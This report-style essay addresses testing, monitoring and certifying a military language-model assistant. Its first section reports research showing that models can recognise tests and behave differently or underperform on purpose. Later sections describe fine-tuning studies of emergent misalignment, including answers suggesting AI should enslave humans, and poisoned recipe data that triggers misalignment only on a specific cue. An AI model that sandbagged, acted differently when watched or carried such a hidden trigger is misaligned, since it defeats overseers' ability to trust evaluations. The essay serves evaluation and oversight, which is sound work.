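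A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. Li and colleagues review evidence that a model may behave well because it is under test, behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters, or deliberately underperform. In several earlier experiments, researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by directly altering the internal signal for this recognition. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

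Most of this evidence comes from tests of honesty or obedience, where a model might gain by behaving differently. A model summarising fuel reports has no obvious reason to do so, and the effect on the staff assistant's accuracy is probably small. The effect could be larger in tests of whether the assistant refuses an improper order or resists hostile text.

Realism is a good precaution, and operational testers already value it. They can use the brigade's real message formats, include the routine traffic that surrounds an important report, and avoid batches in which every message contains a trap. Exercise messages often carry the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. On an isolated network, testers could remove the word from the assistant's copies and keep it on the officers' copies. They could also mix test batches with real ones from the past and ask the model to separate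 them, as Li and colleagues did. If the model does this well, the testers should look for the features that distinguish the test batches.

### Limits on use and live monitoring

One reply is that the Army does not need to test everything, because it could restrict the assistant to the conditions in which it did well, watch it while it works, and switch it off when something looks wrong. The AI test manual calls for testers to support automatic alerts and a way to disengage a system. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks each input and output and passes the work to a simpler but more dependable alternative if the main model seems unable to handle the task.

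For the brigade, the alternative is an officer writing the summary by hand. Suppose the monitor catches 80 percent of the confused batches and wrongly flags 10 percent of the routine ones. The assistant's accuracy on the batches that get past the monitor stays at 95 and 60 percent. For every 100 batches, the results are:

| | Test mix (80/20) | Field mix (40/60) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts without the monitor | 12 | 26 |
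| Faulty drafts with the monitor | 5 | 7 |
| Summaries that officers write by hand | 24 | 52 |

The monitor removes about three quarters of the faulty drafts in the field, but the officers then have to write more than half of the summaries themselves when they are busiest, and they will make mistakes of their own. If the Army has cut the watch team because the assistant saves work, nobody may be free to write them.

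The monitor may also fail on the inputs that matter most. Its designers must define "unusual" from the data they have, so a new kind of report could get past the monitor for the same reason it confuses the assistant. An enemy who learns that contradictory messages shut the assistant down could send many of them. The guidebook therefore adds tests of whether the monitor can detect in real time when the model is undependable, whether the switch happens promptly, and whether a human substitute is too tired or distracted to do the job.

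Restrictions work better when they limit what an error can do. If the assistant can only write drafts, and has no means of sending messages or changing the document store, the worst result of a hostile instruction is a misleading draft that an officer may still catch. Unlike any test, this restriction protects even against attacks nobody has thought of. A rule that officers should use the assistant only for routine reports is weaker, because it relies on someone to judge whether a report is routine, sometimes in the middle of the night.

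The reply therefore gives good reason to restrict and monitor the assistant, but little reason to test it less. The agency would need to add the monitor and the handover to its user trial, including some sessions where the assistant stops halfway through a busy night. Officers would also have to keep writing some summaries by hand in ordinary weeks, or they would be out of practice when the alarm goes off.

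## Can reliability growth curves track a fine-tuned model?

Watch officers, red teams and monitors will find failures in the staff assistant, and the contractor will try to fix them. Each fix creates a new configuration with few test results of its own. If testers could combine those results with earlier ones, they would need far fewer new cases. Weapon engineers have combined results this way since the 1960s with reliability growth curves, which show how a system's failure rate falls as testing exposes faults and engineers remove them.

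### Test, find, fix and retest

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the basic cycle. Engineers run the system until it fails, look for the root cause and change the design. Then they test again to check that the fault is gone and the change has not caused new ones. Early fixes usually help most, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first.

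The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011) distinguishes a repair, which restores a failed part to its original state, from a fix, which changes the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures to make the failure rarer. A watch officer who rejects a bad draft and asks for another has only made a repair, because tomorrow's drafts are no more likely to be right. An example of a fix is deleting an obsolete order from the document store.

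When engineers make fixes during a test, reliability rises in many small steps, which a smooth curve can approximate. If they save all the fixes for the end, reliability stays level during the test and then jumps. Most programmes do some of both. The staff assistant's contractor could edit an instruction within an hour, but would probably collect new training examples for months before changing the weights.

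### From Duane's plots to Crow's model

In 1964 the engineer James Duane studied test records from aircraft equipment, including generators and jet engines. He divided total failures by total test hours so far, then plotted this average against the hours on two logarithmic axes. The points fell roughly on a downward-sloping straight line. Duane thought a slope of about 0.5 would suit almost any system, but the Department of Defense's handbook reports slopes from 0.23 to 0.53 for systems measured in hours or miles, and from 0.27 to 0.64 for missiles.

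Duane's line had no allowance for chance. In the 1970s Larry Crow turned it into a statistical model in which failures arrive at random, at a rate that changes as testing goes on. The Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised the result, now usually called the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by time $t$ is

$$E[N(t)] = \lambda t^{\beta}$$

and the failure rate at that moment is

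$$\rho(t) = \lambda \beta t^{\beta - 1}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\beta$ the shape. Reliability is growing if $\beta$ is below 1, because failures are becoming rarer. The failure rate is constant if $\beta$ is 1, and reliability is declining if $\beta$ is above 1. The slope of Duane's line is $1 - \beta$.

Suppose testers stop at time $T$, after $F$ failures at times $X_1$ to $X_F$. The estimates are

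$$\hat\beta = \frac{F}{\sum_{i=1}^{F} \ln(T/X_i)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{F}{T^{\hat\beta}}$$

The later a failure occurs, the less it adds to the sum, down to almost nothing at the end of the test. With a constant failure rate, each failure adds 1 on average, so $\hat\beta$ is near 1. If most failures came early, the sum is larger and $\hat\beta$ is smaller. The estimated current failure rate is $\hat\beta F/T$, the average rate multiplied by $\hat\beta$.

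Suppose the staff assistant completes 10,000 tasks while the contractor fixes faults along the way, and testers record 20 serious failures. The 20 logarithms add up to 40, so $\hat\beta$ is 20/40, or 0.5, and $\hat\lambda$ is 20/√10,000, or 0.2. The fitted curve puts half of the failures in the first 2,500 tasks. The assistant averaged one serious failure per 500 tasks over the whole test, but the fitted rate at the end of it is one per 1,000.

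That second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 failures. A large-sample approximation gives a 90 percent interval from about one failure per 600 tasks to one per 1,700. The growth model was also built for hours and miles rather than tasks, though the handbook allows engineers to use the planning version of the model for separate trials when there are many trials and failures are rare.

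An example in the handbook shows what testers gain by pooling results. A system failed 5 of 14 trials in its first configuration, then 3 of 19, 4 of 15 and 4 of 20 in the next three. From the last 20 trials alone, testers could claim with 80 percent confidence that the final configuration works at least 69 percent of the time. The growth model also uses the 48 earlier trials and raises that figure to 78 percent. The extra nine percentage points are justified only if the reliability of all four configurations follows a single growth curve.

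### Projecting the effect of fixes

Planners use a different calculation when engineers save their fixes for the end of the test. Suppose the contractor makes no changes to the assistant during 10,000 tasks, and testers again count 20 serious failures. Four come from a weakness in the base model that the contractor doesn't plan to address. The other 16 come from eight failure modes that the contractor will try to fix.

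The fix-effectiveness factor is the share of a mode's failure rate that a fix removes. It averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 in the past programmes that the Department of Defense's handbook draws on. It may be higher for software fixes, according to the handbook. At 0.70, fixes would reduce the 16 failures to 4.8. Adding the four unfixed ones gives 8.8 failures per 10,000 tasks, or one per 1,136 tasks.

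This is too optimistic, because the test will not have exposed every failure mode. Crow's projection therefore adds the rate at which new modes were still appearing at the end of the test, multiplied by the average effectiveness factor. If new modes were appearing at 4 per 10,000 tasks, this adds 2.8, and the projection becomes 11.6 failures per 10,000 tasks, or one per 860. The projection would be one failure per 750 tasks with a factor of 0.55, and one per 1,020 with a factor of 0.85.

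The rate of one per 1,136 is still useful as a ceiling, which the handbook calls the growth potential. The assistant could approach it if testing exposed every fixable mode and the fixes kept working equally well. To exceed it, the contractor would have to make better fixes or deal with the base model's weakness. The Crow-AMSAA curve has no such ceiling, so the curve in the earlier example predicts one failure per 10,000 tasks when extended to a million tasks, whether or not anyone can fix the base model.

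Effectiveness factors often come from experts' judgment, and the National Research Council warned that this limits how far a projection should be trusted when a weapon has fallen far short of its reliability target. Testers of a language model can measure the factor instead, because they can run more trials than any missile programme could afford. They could write 1,000 new batches containing the kind of contradiction that caused a failure, and run the old and new versions on all of them. If the old version fails on 50 batches and the new one on 15, the fix has removed 70 percent of the failures.

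The projection also depends on the fixes causing no new failure modes. Suppose they work as well as planned but introduce a fault that appears once per 1,000 tasks. That adds 10 failures per 10,000 tasks and raises the total from 11.6 to 21.6, slightly worse than before the contractor fixed anything.

### Which assumptions survive fine-tuning

Testers can count failures if they define a failure narrowly, for example as a missing casualty report, and if software or an officer checks every draft. They should not build a curve from the watch officers' corrections, because officers who check less carefully correct fewer drafts, and the curve would show that drop as reliability growth.

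The failures also have to be independent, as test cases do, but one contradictory order might cause errors in six summaries in a night. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for sequences in which each result depends on earlier ones.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder with a language model than with most equipment. An engineer can examine a cracked bracket, and a programmer can reproduce a fault in ordinary software, change the code and see that the fault has gone. But the staff assistant might write a bad summary of a particular batch only one time in five, so one good draft after a fix proves little. Twenty good drafts in a row would be more convincing, because an unfixed assistant would produce them only about 1 percent of the time.

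How far engineers can isolate a cause, and how far a fix affects anything else, depends on which part of the system they change:

| Fix | Can engineers isolate the cause? | Does everything else stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that holds back drafts with a missing casualty report | They don't need to, because the filter catches the result | Yes, apart from good drafts that it holds back by mistake |
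| Deleting an obsolete order from the document store | Usually, by running the batch with and without the order | Yes, for batches that did not retrieve the order |
| Rewriting a system instruction | Sometimes, by comparing drafts under the old and new wording | Perhaps not, because the instruction comes before every input |
| New weights | Rarely | Perhaps not, because any draft could change |

A filter comes closest to a hardware fix. Engineers can run it over all 10,000 stored drafts and count the ones it would have stopped, without generating new ones. The filter doesn't change the remaining drafts, so their old results still apply. Testers also need to count the good drafts it blocks, because otherwise the contractor could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

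Deleting a document is nearly as easy to check if the system logs the passages it retrieves, because the log shows which batches used the old order. Adding a document is riskier, since it may push a useful passage out of the model's input. After adding an instruction, engineers have to generate fresh drafts across the whole range of tasks. They would have to do the same after changing the weights, but with less idea of where to look for problems, and there is evidence that fine-tuning can damage behaviour unrelated to the new examples. The handbook's assumption that attempted fixes introduce no new failure modes is therefore least safe when the fix is more fine-tuning.

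Test conditions have to stay constant regardless of the fix. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test and fix a system in the cold and then test it in the heat. Its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. The staff assistant's share of faulty drafts likewise rose when the fighting started, although the assistant had not changed. A quiet month would lower that share, and the contractor might get credit for the improvement.

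*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that the same software can be much more reliable under one user's pattern of use than another's. Testers can partly address this by plotting routine and confused batches separately. The council thought a separate curve for every environment might be somewhat extreme, but two or three seem reasonable for a system whose results vary this much.

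### Growth curves for machine learning

The handbook was written mainly for hardware. According to EverySpec, an online library of military standards, the 2009 edition was not meant to cover planning or testing for software reliability growth, and included software failures only when they appeared in system tests. Software has its own growth models, many built on the same kind of random process as Crow's. Researchers have since tried several of them on machine learning.

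Most of the field data come from driverless cars. California requires companies to report disengagements, which happen when the software or the test driver decides that it is unsafe to continue in self-driving mode, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 of them from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019:

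| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2 percent (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7 percent |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14 percent |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1 percent (not distinguishable from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much further. Testers of the staff assistant should likewise divide failures by the number of tasks, or the assistant will look less reliable in a busy brigade. The decline in Waymo's rate was almost two standard errors from zero under the usual formula. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that formula assumes, and after correcting for this, Pan and colleagues concluded that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

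This is good evidence that testers can measure reliability growth in a system that includes machine learning and keeps changing, but weaker evidence about why the rate fell. The companies might have fixed faults, chosen easier routes or told drivers to wait longer before taking over. Disengagement counts also exclude dangerous moments when nobody took over.

Results also depend on the choice of growth model, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes of an earlier study of Waymo's disengagements. This matters most for long forecasts. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), for example, uses the Crow-AMSAA model to estimate how many test miles a driverless car needs to reach a target failure rate. A small error in $\beta$ could change that estimate by many miles.

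Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025) that is closer to fine-tuning. Faddi's team attacked an image classifier with deliberately altered pictures, retrained it, and counted its mistakes as they went. Their growth models tracked how defects were discovered better when they included the conditions of each round, such as the mix of attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during retraining, which a curve that only rises would have missed.

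*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) questions the usual assumption that software approaches perfect reliability with enough testing. It cites a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen to add together two streams of failures, one that becomes rarer with testing and one that stays constant. This model would suit the staff assistant, whose base-model weakness would cause four failures in every 10,000 tasks no matter how many instructions the contractor rewrote.

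The data needed to fit reliability growth curves to language models are missing. Pan and colleagues propose treating each retraining as a corrective action and comparing the failure rate before and after it. To do this with models in service, researchers would need a log of each failure, the number of tasks and the exact version in use. Pan and colleagues report that no public repository yet has such a log for language-model agents. The Army could create one for the staff assistant at modest cost, since the software already handles every report and draft.

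### Where a curve still helps

The National Research Council considered using growth models to plan a test programme, track progress and make forecasts. It accepted them for planning, because engineers know little about a system before testing starts and no other method is clearly better. At the time, the test director's office required programmes to include a growth curve in their test plans but didn't prescribe how to draw it.

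With a planning curve, the Army could avoid agreeing to an impossible schedule. On the assistant's fitted curve, reaching one failure per 2,000 tasks would take 40,000 tasks in total. At ten summaries a day each, one brigade would need eight years to complete the remaining 30,000, while 30 brigades would need 100 days. The estimate is rough because planners have a table of historical growth rates for missiles but not for language models.

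The council also accepted growth models for tracking, as long as engineers check the assumptions. It found that in many cases the models seemed only to fit a curve to the data, and doubted that they did this better than ordinary regression. For the staff assistant, a tracking curve is reasonable between retrainings, while the contractor changes filters and documents and the mix of tasks stays steady. The Army should not use it to predict next year's failure rate. The council opposed such forecasts unless someone validated the model thoroughly, and expected that validation would usually show the models failing beyond the very near future.

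New weights are the hardest case, because a refitted curve can hide a bad version. Suppose the contractor installs new weights after the first 10,000 tasks, and the assistant then fails four times in the next 1,000, or once per 250 tasks. If testers refit the curve to all 24 failures, $\hat\beta$ rises only from 0.5 to 0.57, and the estimated current rate is one failure per 800 tasks. The estimate is too low because most of the data come from the old weights. In its software handbook, CSIAC (2013) advises engineers not to use the curve to assess the latest configuration or to extrapolate if configuration changes make it fit badly.

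Testers can still use the old curve to decide when to suspend the new version. The curve predicts about one failure in those 1,000 tasks. If it still holds, an agency that suspends the new version after a fourth failure would do so needlessly only about 2 percent of the time. But if the new weights fail once per 250 tasks, this rule has only a 57 percent chance of triggering a suspension within the first 1,000 tasks, so the lack of a suspension is not evidence that the new version is safe.

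The handbook allows engineers to restart a curve when a new test environment introduces new failure modes or the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A new base model would justify a restart, and the Army should treat any change of weights the same way. Testers would then count tasks from zero and would again need about 2,300 without a serious failure to show, with 90 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

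## When does an update need a new test, and what can a certificate cover?

Experiments on fine-tuning show that a few hundred new training examples can noticeably change a model's behavior, even on subjects the examples never mention and even if they move each weight by only a tiny amount. This is a reason to count from zero after every change of weights, although doing so is expensive and the contractor could object that it is excessive for such a small update.

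### Damage outside the trained task

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions with answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Its score on MMLU, a four-option exam on many academic subjects, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Engineers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

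LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, helped at first. The share of unsafe answers was only 2.4 percent after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8 percent after 5,000.

An army might welcome fewer refusals, since *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* found that models refused as many as 98.2 percent of military questions. But the change in Guo and colleagues' experiment was unintended. If fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident, it could presumably remove other useful behaviors, such as stating that a battalion has not reported.

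Careful training can avoid much of the damage. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned their military model on 1.6 million records and compared it with its base model on six general tests. They found only one statistically significant loss, in school arithmetic at the lowest of three reasoning settings. Their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was at most a fiftieth of the one Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. This probably explains part of the difference.

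The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. Suppose the staff assistant is choosing between "damaged" and "intact" for the bridge, and $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of "damaged". For small changes,

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_i g_i \, \Delta\theta_i$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $g_i$ is how strongly $z$ responds to it. Say fine-tuning moves each of 3 billion weights by one millionth, and every $g_i$ is 0.001 in size. If the signs are random, the effects nearly cancel and $z$ moves by about 0.00005. If they all line up, $z$ moves by 3, and the probability of "damaged" rises from 5 to 51 percent. The weights have moved equally far in both cases. Real updates fall somewhere in between.

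A small shift can also grow as the model writes, because each word affects the ones after it. When Guo and colleagues made a fine-tuned model begin its replies with "I'm sorry", its rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.6 percent to 2.1 percent, with no change to its weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code unasked and without warning. According to a press release from *Nature* (2026), which published the work, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to coding about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called the effect emergent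 misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One model trained on secure code for the same requests. Another trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the original questions. Betley's team suspected that the original model was picking up the malicious intent implied by its insecure-code dataset.

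Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of prompts on other subjects, respectively.

In the broadest replication, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a model whose rate of deception rose from 10 to 55 percent would score 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relation to model size. The 0.001 score may be partly due to that model's design, because the fine-tuning method applied to less of the model.

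Domingues and colleagues also found that a single score can miss a change in behaviour. After fine-tuning on the insecure-code data, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

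The exact rates deserve caution. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and thresholds in *Position*, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Odd but harmless training data, such as unpopular tastes in art, also produced rates of about 5 percent. They argue that many studies have not ruled out a general loss of ability as the cause of the misalignment.

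Ordinary forgetting is probably a greater risk for an honest contractor. Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls for 12 of their datasets, using the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly shifted. But a military training set may contain a small amount of bad material, and Dubiński and colleagues showed how easily a test can miss its effect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified a fishing trip.

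The military equivalent might be fine-tuning an assistant on reports from a battalion whose officers habitually understated their losses. The assistant could learn to understate losses only when it sees that battalion's message template. A regression test in a neutral format would miss the problem, so testers should use every format that appears in the training data.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

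Suppose the contractor retrains the staff assistant, and testers give the old and new versions the same 500 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 403 | 22 |
| **Old version fails** | 30 | 45 |

The pass rate has risen from 85 to 86.6 percent. To see whether chance could explain the rise, testers can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 448 tasks on which the versions agree. If the update made no net difference, each of the other 52 tasks would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The test statistic is

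$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 22)^2}{30 + 22} = \frac{64}{52} \approx 1.2$$

The result is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the test does not show a net gain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27 percent of the time. Some researchers first subtract 1 from the gap to allow for small counts, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. Here, that lowers the result to 49/52, or about 0.94. With 52 changed tasks, the update would have needed to fix 34 and break only 18 to pass the threshold.

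The average also hides 22 regressions, or 5.2 percent of the tasks the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these negative flips and found no signal that reliably predicts them across updates, so testers have to run the tasks to find them. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative-flip rates above 60 percent in some updates of base models, though a small drop in a summary's score could count as a negative flip. Flips were more common when the overall gain was small, which is when an official might assume little had changed.

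A regression may do more harm than an old failure of the same kind. After six months, watch officers know that the assistant mishandles contradictory fuel reports, and they check those. If an update then causes errors in grid references, the officers have no reason to start checking them, because the assistant has always got them right.

Testers should look at what the 22 failures are before deciding anything. If the update fixed 30 badly organised drafts but caused five missing casualty reports, the commander is worse off despite the higher pass rate. Testers also need to find out which failures the update caused, because the old version would give some different results if run twice. Running each of the 22 tasks ten more times on each version takes 440 drafts. If a task now fails eight times in ten on the new version and once in ten on the old, the regression is almost certainly real.

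### How much worse is acceptable?

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that they are equally good. At the medium reasoning setting, FitzGerald and colleagues' military model made 28 percent more errors than its base model on a test of school science, and they counted this as a tie. At the low setting it made 29 percent more errors in arithmetic, and they counted this as a loss. The science result was less precise, so a similar deterioration was harder to establish. Under their rule for ties, a contractor could avoid finding regressions by running small tests.

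Drug trials use a better rule, called non-inferiority. Before the test, officials decide how much worse the new version may be, and it passes only if the data rule out anything worse than that. The Army might choose a margin of 2 percentage points. At ten summaries a day, that would mean at most one more faulty draft every five days.

In the worked example, the new version scores 1.6 points better, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 points worse to 4.4 points better. It therefore passes with a 2-point margin but would fail with a 1-point margin, even though the gain is not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The observed gain helped it pass. A new version truly equal to the old one would need about 2,000 shared tasks for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 8,200 with a 1-point margin.

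A margin can let small losses add up. If each of five updates is 2 points worse than the one before, the assistant ends up 10 points worse without ever failing. Testers should therefore compare each update with the version that went through the full operational test, so someone has to keep that version working. A margin is also unsuitable for the most serious errors. Officials can accept slightly clumsier summaries, but they should investigate every new case of a missing casualty report.

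### Automated regression suites

Repeating 500 tasks by hand for every update is impractical. Under the Department of Defense's AI test manual, testers of the systems it covers are to automate regression testing as far as possible and identify how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

*Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that could help, which a Virginia Tech team designed with sponsorship from the test director's office. The harness would connect a model to test data and scoring software, send it each test case, score the answers and show the results on a dashboard. It is designed to work with models on the tester's own computers and with models that testers can reach only through a vendor's service.

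The prototype is much simpler. It loads a trained model and a dataset in one common software format and calculates standard scores. Freeman and colleagues thought a harness for classifiers would be fairly straightforward to build, but concluded that one for language models needs more research on measures, data and competing objectives. Their design also does not distinguish a language model from the system around it, which they left to future work. To test the staff assistant, the harness would have to run its documents, instructions and filters along with the model.

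With those additions, the test agency could run a test suite overnight whenever anything changes. The suite would include ordinary batches, batches with planted facts that software can check, and every serious past failure. It should also test behavior that no update is supposed to affect, such as refusals, arithmetic and resistance to hostile text.

Like the main test set, the suite has to stay private, as Freeman and colleagues recommend, and it needs new batches from each exercise.

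### Reusing old results at a discount

Suppose the old version passed 850 of 1,000 drafts, and the new one has passed 80 of its first 100. The new results alone give 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Testers could add the old results at a discount by counting each old draft as a fraction $a$ of a new one:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{a \times 850 + 80}{a \times 1{,}000 + 100}$$

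If $a$ is 0.2, the old drafts count as 200, and the estimate is 250/300, or 83 percent, with a margin of about 4 points. But if the new version's true rate is only 70 percent, testers should expect an estimate of about 80 percent, 10 points too high. The extra precision from the discounted drafts depends on assuming that the versions are alike, which is what the test should establish.

The agency should therefore set $a$ before it sees the new results, based on how much the change could affect. If the clerk replaces one order, old results for batches that never retrieved that order still count in full. If the instructions change, counting old results at a discount is reasonable if the versions agree on nearly all the shared tasks. If the weights change, old results can help testers decide where to look, but the count of drafts without a serious error restarts at zero.

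### A retest ladder

For the staff assistant, the triggers for new testing that the AI test manual requires could form a ladder:

| What changes | Minimum new test | Which old results still count | New trial with officers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Batches that use the changed passage, including some with conflicting orders | All results that did not depend on the passage | No |
| System instructions | The whole automated suite, with officers reading a sample of drafts | Most, at a discount | Only if the drafts look different |
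| Fine-tuned weights | The whole suite, unseen batches scored by a jury, and attempts to mislead the model | Few, and none for rare errors | A short one with planted errors |
| Base model | A full operational test, including a red team | None, except as a comparison | Yes |

The level of testing a change needs depends on how much of the system's behavior it could affect, regardless of its size, so a new 200-page order may need less testing than one new sentence in the instructions. When the weights change, the officers take part in testing again because the share of errors they catch may change too.

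Three further rules would prevent abuse. Any serious regression should move the update to the next rung. A long run of small changes should eventually trigger the whole suite, since a brigade that replaces one order a day will have replaced almost all of its document store by the end of a campaign. A new use should trigger a test even if the software stays the same, for example if the brigade starts using the assistant to draft orders.

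The contractor could probably get new weights through the third rung within the Pentagon's 30-day target if the agency had the batches and officers ready. A new base model would usually take longer.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers want to retrain. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

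A plan describes the changes the maker expects to make. It sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks. A company that sells software for spotting tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a version only if it finds at least as many tumours as before in an independent set of images. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

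The Army could write something similar for the staff assistant. It might allow the contractor to retrain the assistant every quarter on new exercise batches, from the same base model and with the same training settings. Each version would have to score within 2 points of the originally tested one and make no new serious omissions on the suite.

This would work well for the lower rungs of the ladder, but the comparison with medicine is weaker for new weights. Software for spotting tumours has a narrow task, and a biopsy can often show later whether it was right. A summary can go wrong in ways that no acceptance test covers, and fine-tuning may damage something that no one thought to measure when writing the plan. The tumour software also does not normally face an opponent, whereas an enemy who finds a weakness in a military model will use it.

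Another difference is that the FDA can inspect a device maker and act against an unsafe device, while the Army has only the powers it wrote into the contract. The device maker also usually decides when its software changes, but the staff assistant's contractor may depend on a vendor who withdraws the base model. Finally, a device maker runs most of its own tests under the plan, whereas the Army's test agency would have to run the assistant's acceptance tests to preserve the independence that Congress wanted.

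The law on major weapons makes such a plan hard to justify, because the items "actually tested" cannot include a version that does not exist yet. An Army official could still authorise future versions for the brigade's use, but should not present that decision as the director's finding.

### What a certificate would state

A defensible certificate would let a watch officer or an auditor work out whether it applies tonight. For the staff assistant it might read as follows:

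| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The hash of the weights, the exact instructions and temperature, the software versions, and the rules for adding documents |
| Uses | Drafting one-page summaries that a watch officer corrects; no orders or target lists |
| Users | Watch officers who have taken the two-hour class and finished the practice |
| Conditions | English reports in the brigade's own formats; no machine-translated reports |
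| Evidence | 433 of 500 tasks passed, with a margin of 3 points; officers caught 29 of 48 planted errors; weak when orders conflict |
| Expiry | Six months after the test |
| Monitoring | A monthly audit of 200 approved summaries by an officer who did not work on them |
| Triggers | Any change on the ladder, a new kind of report, or an audit that finds more than an agreed number of faults |
| Rollback | A complete copy of the last certified version, and the name of the officer who can restore it |

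The brigade's orders change daily, so a certificate for one exact set of files in the document store would lapse within a day. The certificate can instead state the limits that the test covered, for example that only two named clerks may add files and that they must remove an old order when they add its replacement. Testers would then try several document stores within those limits and a few outside them.

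An expiry date is useful even if nobody changes the software, because the incoming reports and the officers' habits change over time. Six months is a guess, and the agency could lengthen the period if repeated audits find no deterioration.

Rollback also needs a test. If the brigade restores March's weights in September, the old model will run with September's orders and with officers who are used to a different version. That combination may never have existed. Until testers have tried it, writing the summaries by hand for a night may be safer than rolling back.

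A system that uses a hosted model could not get this kind of certificate if the vendor can change the model without notice, because nobody could truthfully fill in the first line.

### Three ways to authorise a changing system

The Army could certify each version separately. Commanders would then know that officers had tried the version in use. But if the contractor delivers new weights every three months and each test takes three months, the brigade will always be using a version that the contractor has already replaced. Four full user trials a year would also take about 1,150 hours of officers' time, not counting the time needed to write batches and score drafts.

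Certifying the update process is faster because officials would approve the contractor's methods, the suite and the pass marks once, and every version that passed would go into use. Keeping bad versions out of use would then depend on the suite. The agency could measure how well the suite catches them by submitting versions it had damaged on purpose, such as one trained on summaries that understate losses from a single battalion. If the suite rejected ten out of ten such versions, the agency could say with 90 percent confidence that the suite catches at least 79 percent of versions like them. The suite could still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to imitate.

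Limited use under monitoring requires the least testing in advance. The safest form is to run the new version on live reports without showing officers its drafts, while they keep using the old one. In 30 days this would give testers about 300 pairs of drafts to compare. It would not show how officers react to the new drafts, so a few watch teams could then use the new version for routine reports. Monitoring would still be slow to reveal rare errors.

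The best choice depends on the change and on what an error could do. For changes to documents and instructions, certifying the process is sensible because the agency can see how far the effects reach and undo them quickly. If a commander uses the assistant's summaries to move troops, every change of weights or base model should have its own certificate. Limited use is a good way to gather evidence on a new version before the certification decision, and may be enough on its own for routine letters that their authors read before signing. Limited use becomes dangerous if it has no end date, because the brigade will come to rely on the assistant whether or not anyone has certified it.
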